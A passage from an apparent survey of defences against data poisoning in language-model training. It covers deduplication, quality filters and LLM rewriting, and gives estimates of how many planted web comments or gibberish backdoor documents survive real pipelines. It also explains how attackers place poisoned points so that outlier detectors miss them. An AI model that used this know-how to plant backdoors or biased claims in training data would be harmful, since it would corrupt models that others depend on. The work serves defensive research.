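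Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20, as did *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). This takes 80 times as many hashes as FineWeb but separates near-copies from merely similar documents more sharply:

| Jaccard similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% |

Small edits reduce J quickly, because each changed word can alter five sequences. In a document of 504 words with 500 distinct five-word sequences, changing one word in every 20 alters 125 of the sequences, which lowers J to 0.6 and the chance of a match under FineWeb's settings to 21%. The clustering step partly makes up for this by grouping two edited copies together if both match a third. Deduplication therefore removes more of a large family of lightly edited copies than you would expect from the 21%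 chance for a single pair.

### Mass copying

Deduplication is very effective against an attacker who publishes the same document many times. If 250 identical poisoned documents reach the filter together, it removes 249 of them, a true positive rate of 99.6%. If the attacker publishes 10,000 copies, the filter still leaves only one.

The filter also removes a lot of harmless text. FineWeb's deduplication reduced 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. But developers want to remove those copies anyway, so the protection against mass copying has no extra downside.

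Deduplication may keep an altered copy of a document and discard the original. Suppose nine websites republish a genuine news article with one sentence altered. MinHash would almost certainly put all ten versions in one cluster, and a rule that keeps one document at random would discard the genuine article nine times out of ten. A developer with provenance records could keep the version from the original publisher.

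### The same passage on unrelated pages

Comments are harder to catch because the pages around them differ. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted in their simulation averaged 37.5 words. A 37-word comment contains 33 five-word sequences. If it appears on two otherwise unrelated pages with 500 distinct sequences each, the pages share 33 sequences out of 967, so J is about 0.03. Under FineWeb's settings, the chance that MinHash matches the pages is about one in 39 billion. This fits the team's finding that a document-level deduplication filter did not affect whether planted comments survived.

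A developer can look for repeated passages instead of repeated documents. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one sequence and built a suffix array, which lists every position in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Copies of a passage end up next to each other in this list, so a program can find them in one pass. The team removed repeated runs of at least 50 tokens and left the rest of each document in place.

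*GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to FineWeb because MinHash misses many repeated passages that make up only a small part of a document. The method kept the first occurrence of each passage and deleted later ones.

This has about an even chance of catching the 37-word comment. English text averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so the comment is about 49 tokens long, close to the limit. A slightly longer comment would lose its later copies, but an attacker who knows the limit can write a shorter one. Changing a word in the middle also breaks the run.

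A lower limit would catch more planted comments but would also delete more quotations, legal notices and stock phrases. Lee and colleagues warn that attributions often repeat across documents, so even the ordinary version of this method could delete a claim's source and leave the claim.

### Comparing meaning

Semantic deduplication tries to find documents that say the same thing in different words. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, 2023) introduced a widely used version that removed half of a subset of the LAION image dataset with little loss of model performance. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how it works on text. A small language model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The program groups documents with similar embeddings, then measures the cosine similarity of each pair within a group, which is close to 1 when two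 embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

Developers often treat two documents as duplicates if their similarity exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.95. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a softer rule, under which a document accumulates penalties from several close matches instead of being dropped after one. Its developers wanted to keep similar technical documents that contain different information. The rule could also keep a poisoned document that has only one or two close matches.

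Semantic deduplication could catch a poisoned article that an attacker has fully reworded, which MinHash would probably miss. It is less likely to catch a poisoned comment, because an embedding of a whole page mostly reflects the page's main topic. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), for instance, describes a pipeline that embeds each part of a document separately and averages the results, so a 37-word comment on a long page has little effect on the average. If two pages containing the comment are about different topics, the program may never compare them, since it only checks pairs within a group.

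### What reworded copies do to a model

Rewording helps an attacker only if the model still learns from the altered copies. The best evidence on this comes from research on copyright traps, which are unusual passages that authors hide in their own work. If a model predicts a trap much better than similar text that was not in its training data, its developer probably trained it on that work. Earlier traps needed up to 1,000 identical copies, which deduplication would remove.

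Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested traps whose copies differ slightly. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 books, each containing ten versions of a 100-token passage. They then measured how often a test ranked a planted passage as more familiar to the model than an unseen one, where 0.5 is guessing:

- With ten identical copies, the score was 0.90.
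- With 4 of the 100 tokens replaced in each altered copy, it was 0.87.
- With 32 replaced, it was 0.68.
- With a single copy, it was 0.59.

When the team spread the four replacements evenly, the longest run shared by any two versions averaged 41 tokens, too short for the usual 50-token rule to catch. The score was still 0.86. The team acknowledges that someone could use the technique to plant misinformation but did not test this.

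A follow-up, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation compared with an exact copy. Across four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced contributed up to 0.19 times as much.

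Paraphrases contributed less than lightly edited copies. In tests on one of the four models, a paraphrase contributed between 0.13 and 0.34 times as much as an exact copy, depending on which language model had written it. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more. If these contributions add up, an attacker who changes a tenth of each copy needs about 1.6 times as many copies for the same effect, and one who paraphrases needs three to eight times as many. The extra copies are a modest burden for an attacker who can generate paraphrases automatically.

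These figures are about memorising a particular wording, which many attacks do not require. Souly and colleagues built each of their gibberish documents from a different random extract of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a fresh string of random tokens. The 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor shared almost nothing except the trigger, so MinHash would have found very little overlap between them.

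The evidence that poisoning can shift a model's preferences relies more on repetition. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each experiment, so at their highest poisoning rate each text must have appeared more than a thousand times, even in the smallest model's training data. Removing repeated passages might have weakened that attack considerably, at least for texts above the length limit. It is not yet known whether thousands of differently worded comments would shift preferences as much.

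Near-copies are also common in ordinary data, which makes a campaign of reworded text harder to notice. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times word for word. On average, each had about 3,000 further near-copies within ten edits. Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens would still have left about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. The team extrapolated these numbers from 5% of the corpus, and they don't describe typical text because the chosen passages were unusually repetitive. Many near-copies are innocent, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow the same template.

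### Duplicates that developers leave in

Even exact copies can survive, because developers rarely compare every document with every other. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots in FineWeb, but this barely improved their models. In a snapshot from 2013, only a tenth of the text remained, and it was worse than what they had removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. They chose instead to deduplicate each snapshot separately, because this gave better models.

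As a result, FineWeb can contain a copy of a page from every snapshot that captured it. Three poisoned pages captured in all 96 snapshots would become 288 documents. However, the pages would have to stay online for more than a decade, and Souly and colleagues' result for 250 varied documents doesn't show that 288 copies of three texts would work as well.

Developers also split large corpora into parts, called shards, and deduplicate each one separately to save memory. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that after MinHash on a corpus in 16 shards, a second run across the whole corpus would have removed another 45% of the documents. Repeated passages in GneissWeb are also removed shard by shard. If an attacker planted one passage on 250 pages and these fell at random into 100 shards, about 92 shards would contain at least one copy, and deduplication would leave one copy in each.

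Some developers give repeated text more weight, on the theory that people copy what they find valuable. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one document from each cluster and attaches a weight that grows with the cluster's size. Developers who use these optional weights train more often on documents from larger clusters. The weights are capped for very large clusters, which are usually spam or boilerplate. The cap limits the benefit of posting thousands of copies, but a poisoned article on a few dozen sites could still count for more than an article that appeared only once.

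## Rules, quality classifiers and rewriting in web-text pipelines

The filters in this section check each document separately, by its address, language, layout or style, whereas deduplication compares documents with each other. Together, filtering and deduplication can remove nearly everything a crawler collects. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered open corpus, keeps only 2.1% of its original pool, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Any page is therefore likely to be removed, whether or not it comes from an attacker.

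### What developers built each filter to recognise

Blocklists usually come first because they take little computation. A blocklist of web addresses drops pages from sites already judged to be bad, so it misses a poisoned comment on a respectable site. A blocklist of words drops any page that contains one of them. C4 was filtered with a list of obscene words, which also catches innocent text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran pages generated from a book by Charles Darwin through C4's filters, and the list rejected about half of them because they discussed sexual selection.

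A language classifier then drops pages in languages the developer doesn't want. This cut is large for an English corpus, since only 28.1% of the raw crawl that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues sampled was in English. The classifier identifies English by its words and letter patterns, whether or not the sentences are true or make sense.

The next rules check length, layout and repetition. Many pipelines borrow theirs from Gopher, an earlier language model. Gopher's developers dropped repetitive pages because "excessive repetition is often linked with uninformative content", as quoted in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Another Gopher rule requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter, which removes tables of figures and strings of symbols. C4's rules drop pages with fewer than three sentences. Emami Gohari and colleagues added a readability score to GneissWeb. To calculate it, they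 add the number of words in a document to the number of words with three letters or fewer, then divide the total by the number of sentences. They set different thresholds for different subjects because a single threshold would have removed good scientific and medical writing.

Some developers also filter by perplexity, the measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. For a document of N tokens it is:

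perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens))

CCNet, an early pipeline, used a simple model of word sequences to keep pages that resembled Wikipedia. It scored each page by perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 30 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. This filter can remove random characters because they are hard to predict, but it can miss fluent falsehoods, which can be very predictable.

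A page's perplexity also depends on whether the developer removes the page code first. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. With the code left in, 68.1% of the pages in one set passed a perplexity filter, because the code is highly repetitive and lowers the average perplexity. After the team extracted the text, 1.2% passed. None of the four published pipelines they tested includes a perplexity filter.

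A learned quality classifier often comes near the end of the pipeline. Developers train a small program on examples of good and bad text to tell them apart. A popular choice is fastText, which scores a document by its words and short phrases and mostly ignores how the sentences fit together. It runs on ordinary processors. By contrast, a classifier based on a language model would need about 6,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor to score 15 trillion tokens, according to *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025).

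The text a quality classifier recognises depends on its training examples. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes the examples used to train the filters for PaLM, a Google model, and Pile-CC, an open web corpus. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) does the same for DCLM.

| Classifier | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Wikipedia, books and selected web pages | Common Crawl pages |
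| Pile-CC | Selected web pages | Common Crawl pages |
| DCLM | Instructions with answers, and explanations from a Reddit forum | Pages from RefinedWeb, a web corpus |
| GneissWeb | Synthetic textbooks and articles, and pages that a language model rated as educational | Pages that the same model rated as uneducational |

The classifiers learn to separate encyclopaedia entries, textbooks and helpful answers from the average web page. None of the bad examples was chosen for being malicious, and an attacker can write a false claim in the style of any of the good ones. The classifiers also make odd mistakes on honest text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* examined a classifier trained on DCLM's examples and found that it gave a 0% probability of being high quality to a short notice that a company had set aside $10,000 for medical supplies.

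Filtering with a quality classifier can increase the share of unwanted text. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of open French and English models, reports that quality classifiers tend to give very high scores to leaked questions from the tests that researchers use to compare models. Filtering by those scores therefore increases the questions' share of the remaining text. The same could happen with poisoned text that resembles the classifier's examples of good text.

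Gaperon's own classifier comes closest to checking whether a page is true. Godey and colleagues had a large language model rate 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, with factual accuracy as one of six criteria, and trained a smaller model to imitate its ratings. The smaller model then scored billions of documents, but it processed only the first 512 tokens of each, so it missed any comment at the bottom of a long article. Even within those tokens, it had no source to check claims against.

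### Faulty data that people have already released

The Poison Fountain project gives website owners faulty data for crawlers to collect, so web-text pipelines can be tested on material from outside the laboratory. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026, about half text and half code. Three annotators checked a sample and found that 69.6% of the text documents contained a defect such as a false claim or broken logic.

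The team then ran the text through reproductions of three public pipelines, alongside unfiltered web pages and genuine technical documentation. The table gives the share of documents that survived:

| | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb removed 87% of the poisoned text, but it also removed 99.7% of the genuine documentation. Most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, and FineWeb's rule that most words must contain a letter accounted for 97% of the removals. The falsehoods in the text had no visible effect on what FineWeb removed. Of the 27 text documents FineWeb kept from the annotated sample, 23 were defective.

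The learned classifiers did no better. On its own, DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of genuine English pages from the raw crawl. DCLM's full pipeline removed nearly all of the text in the table, whether poisoned or not.

Nonsense pages from Nepenthes fared worse, with at most 6.7% surviving any of the three pipelines. Nepenthes picks each word according to which words usually follow the previous ones, so its text reads like English for a phrase or two and then stops making sense. However, FineWeb kept 69.1% of the pages from a similar trap built by a blogger. To find out why, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the blogger's page format, filled it with generated nonsense, and changed one feature of the format at a time. The share of pages that survived FineWeb ranged from 92% to zero, although the text was equally nonsensical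 in every version.

Some of this material has already reached training corpora. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites in the first half of 2026, and the team found one Nepenthes page among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents it searched. FineWeb's language classifier had rated that page as English with 0.985 confidence. The researchers trained no models on the material, so its effect is unknown. All three sites belonged to the tools' developers, so their presence in Common Crawl is weak evidence of how often other website owners deploy the tools successfully.

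### Estimating the survival of planted comments

The attackers in those tests controlled the whole page. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who can only add a comment to somebody else's. They call their method HALFLIFE, and it splits the inclusion probability into three stages:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each stage counts only the pages that got through the previous one. The team estimated the stages as follows:

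1. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and detected comments on 3.4% of them.
2. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the real comments with planted ones, which were questions and answers that favoured one company over its rival. After text extraction, 71.9% of the planted comments were still there.
3. They ran the extracted pages through the filters of Dolma 3. The length, symbol and repetition rules kept 28.8%, the English filters kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together that is 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%.

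Multiplying the three stages gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who wants n documents in the corpus has to try about n/p pages. At p = 0.0013, inserting the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor would take roughly 190,000 pages. Only 3.4% of these would have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,400 times. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

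The estimate is rough, partly because the team ran simulations instead of posting on live websites, to avoid harming anyone. On a private test site they confirmed that a posted comment appears in the saved page and in the extracted text, but a real site may have spam filters and moderators that a saved copy doesn't reveal. Many sites also require an account, and in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, about 23% accepted comments without an account. If the attacker used only those pages and the other rates stayed the same, 250 documents would require more than 800,000 sampled pages.

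The figure for the filtering stage comes from a single pipeline, and the results for Poison Fountain show how much pipelines differ. If pages with comments survived other pipelines as often as the average unfiltered page did in the tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, the attacker would need to sample about 67,000 pages to get 250 documents past C4's filters, and about 5 million to get them past DCLM's. The DCLM figure is especially uncertain because it depends on about four surviving pages. Commercial developers may use different crawlers and stricter filters, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for them.

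Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section. The figure shows how much of the crawl could be poisoned through comments, but no plausible campaign would reach all of it.

### What knowledge of the filters is worth

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of similar pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference in how the pipeline treated the two groups, so the true positive rate was barely higher than the false positive rate. The filters removed pages that were too short, too repetitive or not in English, and a 37-word comment seldom changes whether a page meets those criteria.

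This explains why a simulated adaptive attacker did not get significantly better at getting comments through the filters over successive rounds, a result that might otherwise seem reassuring. Graf and colleagues simulated the attacker by asking OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to write comments for three purposes: spreading false claims, defaming public figures and confusing a model about who made it. They placed each comment on a saved page, ran the page through the public filters, and gave GPT-4.1 the results so that it could improve its next attempt.

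The attacker gained nothing from knowing the filters because the comments already passed about as often as ordinary ones, which left little to improve. The result is therefore not evidence that the filters withstood an attack. In one example the team published, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia was on a page that scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

Knowing how a filter works helps an attacker most when their text would otherwise fail or when they control the whole document. The blogger controlled the whole document, and changing only the page format raised the trap's survival rate from 0 to 92%. Someone who can only add a comment could still use the filters to choose better pages, such as ones that would pass anyway, but the refinement experiment did not test this. Graf and colleagues also suggest that attackers could focus on languages with little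 text online, where fewer comments would make up a larger share of the data. They leave open how much either strategy would help.

Keeping filters secret therefore offers little protection against plain, well-written comments. It might help more against unusual material, because attackers would have to guess what the filters reject.

Advertisements did not give attackers a way to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements. In 93% of the slots there was only an empty placeholder, which a script fills when a person opens the page. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser with scripts running. Most of the advertisements now appeared, but usually inside isolated frames whose text does not become part of the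 page. About 6% of the slots did contain text in the page itself, but advertisers had written none of it. The ordinary design of web pages therefore kept the poisoned text out before any filter was applied, almost regardless of how the attacker worded it.

### Whether the surviving comments change a model

Getting poisoned text into the corpus helps an attacker only if the model learns something lasting from it. As the opening section described, clean fine-tuning removed most of the preference shift that Graf and colleagues had planted, especially in their larger models.

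The team also compared poisoned comments written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, as a labelled question and answer, and as plain text without labels. Before fine-tuning, all three formats shifted preferences by 17 to 21 percentage points. Afterwards, in the two largest models, the plain text had no measurable effect, while the labelled question and answer still shifted preferences by 2 to 3 points. Plain text is also the hardest for a developer to pick out by its format. An attacker may have to choose between text that blends in and text whose influence lasts, though the remaining shifts are small enough that chance could account for much of the difference between formats.

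The amount of poison mattered less after fine-tuning than before. After fine-tuning, the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model was 2.6 points when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens and 2.3 points when it made up 0.001%.

Even that smaller dose requires roughly 10,000 comments of average length, since the model trained on about 52 billion tokens and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to sample about 8 million pages to produce a shift of two points. The figure of 190,000 pages applies to a different attack, the gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues showed that natural-sounding preferences get through the filters, while the experiments with 250 documents put gibberish directly into the training data. Nobody has yet shown that a planted comment can both pass a real pipeline and install a lasting behaviour with only 250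 copies.

The attack may be hard to carry out, because the gibberish would have to get past filters designed to remove that kind of text. A backdoor made of ordinary words would be less likely to be filtered out, but in the experiments on agents described in the opening section, installing one reliably took many more than 250 documents.

### Rewriting as a filter

Rewriting web pages with a language model can destroy poison that depends on exact wording, but it also complicates provenance records. Unlike the other filters, it keeps the page and changes its contents.

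Graf and colleagues tested this with the four attacks that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used in their pretraining experiments. They planted each type of poison in about 300 documents that had already passed the quality filters. They then split the text into paragraphs and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. The results varied widely:

| Poison | What the team looked for | Share that survived |
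|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating instructions after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Preference for one company or product | The claim | 65.3% |

A model that paraphrases a text is supposed to keep the meaning and discard incidental wording. It therefore drops a strange string of characters, but it usually keeps a claim that one aircraft manufacturer is better than another, because that claim is part of the meaning. It may even write the claim more clearly.

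Most of the content in the harmful answers survived, but the trigger in the same documents rarely did, so the model being trained would have little chance to learn a connection between the two. That should weaken a backdoor considerably, though the remaining harmful content could have effects of its own. The team found similar or lower survival with other triggers, but the paper reports no test of whether a trigger that is also a natural part of the sentence, such as a common phrase, would survive more often.

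If a developer rewrote the whole corpus and only 1.2% of gibberish documents survived, an attacker would need to sample about 16 million pages to plant 250 of them, instead of 190,000. This assumes that gibberish passes the earlier filters as easily as an ordinary comment, which favors the attacker. Someone planting preferences would need only about 1.5 times as many pages as they would without rewriting.

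Rewriting is an incomplete defence when developers add the rewritten text to a corpus without removing the original, as they often do. According to Emami Gohari and colleagues, Nemotron-CC contains 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, made largely by rephrasing, and 4.4 trillion tokens taken directly from Common Crawl. Rewriting does not remove poison from the Common Crawl tokens. The section on language models as reviewers covers paraphrasing fine-tuning data, where a developer can more easily replace every example.

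### Poison that reads badly

Some attacks need strange text, and ordinary quality filters can be very effective against those. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to help dataset owners prove that a company trained a model on their data. The method teaches a model a secret response to a secret prompt without including the pair in the training data. It searches for token sequences that push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret itself would. These sequences worked in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters when they made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

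A developer who searched the corpus for the secret response would find nothing, but the poisoned samples are a jumble of unrelated words and fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues ran them through a quality classifier that NVIDIA had not designed to detect poisoning, and it marked every one as low quality.

The paper gives no false positive rate. As a rough guide, a classifier built by Godey and colleagues, who labelled their data by the same criteria as NVIDIA's classifier, marked about 12% of its test documents as low quality. Many developers would willingly discard that much web text for reasons unrelated to security.

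Bouaziz and colleagues also suggest filtering by perplexity, but offer less evidence for it. Their poisoned samples had an average perplexity of 8.6 under an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They give no figure for clean text under the same model, so it is unclear whether a threshold could separate poisoned text from clean text.

Winter Soldier does not try to disguise its poison and acknowledges that later work could make it less conspicuous. The perfect score was therefore measured against an attacker who ignored the filter. An adaptive attacker would have to find token sequences that read well and still push the parameters in the right direction. This narrower search might weaken the attack or require much more computation, but the paper does not test either possibility. The comments planted by Graf and colleagues could read well without losing their effect, because a false claim works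 by being understood.

### Scanning code

Developers of coding models filter source files with similar rules. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of open models, removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with overly long lines or too little text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed these filters, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Two thirds of the poisoned files they audited had a defect such as inverted logic, yet 99.7% of the code followed the rules of its programming language. StarCoder2's filters check the form of a file and never run it. The result applies only if somebody uploads the faulty code to a public repository, because the pipeline takes its files from repositories and not from web pages.

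They also tested TrojanPuzzle, a 2024 attack that plants a backdoor in code-completion models. The pipelines kept the poisoned examples nearly as often as their clean counterparts, with a gap of at most 3.3 percentage points.

A developer can also run a security scanner, a program that compares code with a list of known insecure patterns. This assumes that poisoned code matches a pattern on the list and that clean code mostly doesn't. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested this assumption on examples that pair a task description with code that carries it out. The poisoned examples replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job, left the description unchanged and used no trigger. The scanner Semgrep missed some of the poisoned examples and flagged some of the clean ones. Programmers often write insecure code by accident, so even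 a correct alert is weak evidence that anyone meant harm.

Other poison contains no vulnerability for a scanner to find. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes how owners can protect their code by adding material that leaves the programs working but harms models trained on them. CodeQL, another scanner, gave identical alerts for the clean and poisoned versions of 984 examples. The researchers then trained a classifier on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned, far more help than a real defender could expect. Lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more poison made it flag nearly all the clean code too. They interpret this as a failure of one classifier, not proof that the poison is undetectable.

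Looking for unfamiliar code works better when the attack has an unfamiliar trigger. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) trains a simple model of token sequences on a few clean programs, then looks for tokens that make other programs improbable under that model. This is a perplexity filter adapted to code, and in the paper's tests it detected poisoned code well and ran faster than larger models. It relies on the trigger being absent from the clean code used for training. Improta's examples have no trigger, so a search for one would find nothing.

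## Discarding statistical outliers

Before training begins, data sanitisation removes the training points that an anomaly detector scores as suspicious. The detector usually estimates what is normal from the dataset itself, whereas a quality filter compares each document with a fixed standard, such as good English. It then scores each example by how far it departs from that norm, so a developer can use it without knowing what the poison looks like.

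The case for sanitisation assumes that the attacker controls only a small share of the data. If a spam filter learns from 97 clean emails for every 3 poisoned ones, the poisoned emails can only change it much if they affect the model more strongly than ordinary emails do, or shift it in a direction that ordinary emails don't. Either way, they should look unusual. Removing the most unusual emails should also do little harm to the filter, as long as the rest are enough to learn the task.

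Much of the evidence comes from small linear classifiers. To label an email, the classifier represents it as a list of numbers, such as how often each word appears, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and checks whether the total is positive or negative. These classifiers are far simpler than language models, so researchers can get close to calculating the attacker's best move. With a large network, they can usually only try some attacks and see what happens.

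### Five ways to score an example

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022) tested five common detectors. In the table, x is the list of numbers that represents a training example, and y is its label, one of two possible values. The centroid μ_y is the average of all examples with label y, and μ_−y is the average of those with the other label.

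| Detector | Score | High for examples that |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | ‖x − μ_y‖ | are far from the average of their class |
| Slab | size of (x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_−y), ignoring the sign | are far from that average along the line between the two centroids |
| Training loss | loss on (x, y) of a model trained on all the data | the model fits badly |
| Singular-value residual | ‖x − VVᵀx‖, where the columns of V are the k main directions of the data | the main directions don't account for |
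| Nearest neighbours | distance from x to its k-th closest example | have few others nearby |

If an attacker writes an email full of typical spam words and labels it legitimate, it gets a high slab score because its position along the line between the two centroids is near the spam end, far from the centroid of its own label. The centroid distance counts differences in every direction, including those unrelated to spam, so a long legitimate email about gardening may also score highly on it.

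To compute the singular-value residual, the developer finds the few directions that best summarise the data and measures how much of each example lies outside them. An email that combines words in strange ways has a larger residual than an ordinary one. The training-loss detector relies on the assumption that a model trained mostly on clean data will predict labels that differ from the poisoned ones. The next section covers detectors that apply similar scores to a trained network's activations.

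All five detectors estimate what is normal from the data they are checking, which includes the poisoned samples. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle because the outlier scores depend on the training data, the model, or both.

### Placing poisoned points together

The nearest-neighbour detector is the easiest to mislead. With k = 5, it scores each example by the distance to its fifth-closest neighbour. If an attacker adds six identical points, each has five others at distance zero, so all six get the lowest possible score. A developer who then removed the 5% of examples with the highest scores would remove only clean ones.

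Deduplication would reduce those six points to one, but the attacker doesn't need exact copies. Poisoned points pass the nearest-neighbour detector as long as they are closer to each other than the most isolated clean examples are to their neighbours, so the attacker can space them far enough apart to avoid deduplication too.

An attacker can also evade the singular-value residual by placing points together. Suppose m poisoned points all lie at distance a from the origin, in the same direction, which is orthogonal to every clean example. They add m × a² to the data's sum of squares in that direction. The detector keeps the k directions with the largest sums, so it keeps the attacker's direction once m × a² exceeds the k-th largest sum in the clean data. The residual of every poisoned point then falls to zero. A hundred points can achieve this at a tenth of the distance that a single point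 would need.

A group of similar points can also lower its own training loss, because the model learns to fit them during training. In experiments by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), reported in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, the model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly except at low doses of poison.

A centroid is harder to move. If an attacker adds 30 poisoned examples with the same label to 1,000 clean ones split equally between two labels, the poisoned examples make up 30 of the 530 in their class, or 5.7%. If they are all grouped at distance d from the clean centroid, they pull it only 0.057d towards themselves and remain 0.943d away, so grouping them hardly lowers their scores. An attacker who wants to pass the centroid and slab detectors has to choose points that already score below the threshold.

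### Writing the detector into the attack

An attacker who knows the detector can treat its threshold as a rule to obey while searching for the most harmful points. Let D_c be the clean training data with n examples, D_p the poisoned samples, ε their number as a fraction of n, and F the feasible set, which contains every point the detectors would keep. The attacker chooses D_p to

maximise the test loss of the trained model θ̂

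subject to three conditions:

- D_p contains at most εn points.
- Every point in D_p lies in F.
- θ̂ is the model that minimises the training loss on the points of D_c and D_p that lie in F.

The last condition makes the problem computationally intensive, because the attacker would have to retrain the model to find out how much damage each candidate set does. Moving the poisoned points may also change F, since the detectors learn from them. Koh and colleagues developed three ways to approximate the answer. One uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how the trained model would change if a training point changed.

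Attackers can also avoid the retraining by choosing the result first. They pick decoy parameters, the weights of a bad model they want the developer to end up with, and then look for points that pass the detectors and would make training settle on those weights. Training settles where the pulls from all the examples cancel out. At the decoy parameters, the clean examples pull back towards a good model, so the poisoned points have to pull equally hard the other way. Because the decoy parameters are fixed in advance, the attacker can calculate these pulls directly.

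The decoy also helps the attacker evade the training-loss detector. If the developer's model ends up matching the decoy, the attacker knows in advance what loss each poisoned point will have and can keep it low. A point that would have high loss under a good model can have low loss under the poisoned one. Because the detector computes loss with the poisoned model, the clean examples that contradict the poison get the high scores.

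The first version of the paper, from 2018, reports that 3% poison raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative. Earlier attacks that ignored the detectors failed against them, so sanitisation has some value against an attacker who doesn't expect it. Knowing the filters let these attackers succeed, but it gave no clear advantage to the attackers who planted web comments.

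Steinhardt and colleagues used 4,137 Enron emails for training, so 3% is about 124 emails. About 30% of the training emails are spam, so a filter that let everything through would be wrong about 30% of the time on a similar mix. The poisoned filter, with 24% error, is only slightly better than no filter.

Developers of language models can draw only limited conclusions from these experiments. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data and the test set, which is more than an outsider would normally have. The models were linear, so it is unclear how far the calculations carry over to neural networks. The text models counted words and ignored their order, so the poisoned emails needed plausible word counts but did not have to read as sentences. A perplexity filter or a human reader might catch them.

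The attack also aimed to raise the error rate on all inputs, and ordinary testing would reveal a spam filter with a 24% error rate. An attacker who wants a backdoor can succeed with far less poison, which leaves the developer less to detect. A budget of 3% is also unrealistic for pretraining, since it would come to 450 billion tokens in a corpus the size of Apertus's.

### A ceiling on the damage

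A detector that stops every attack researchers try may still fail against a better one. Steinhardt and colleagues looked for a limit on the damage any attack could do. They considered detectors that use the centroid distance and slab scores together, and began with a developer who knows the true centroids of the clean data, so the attacker can't influence the feasible set F. No real developer has this knowledge, but if this defence fails, a realistic version is unlikely to do better.

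Their limit comes from a simple observation. For any model θ, define

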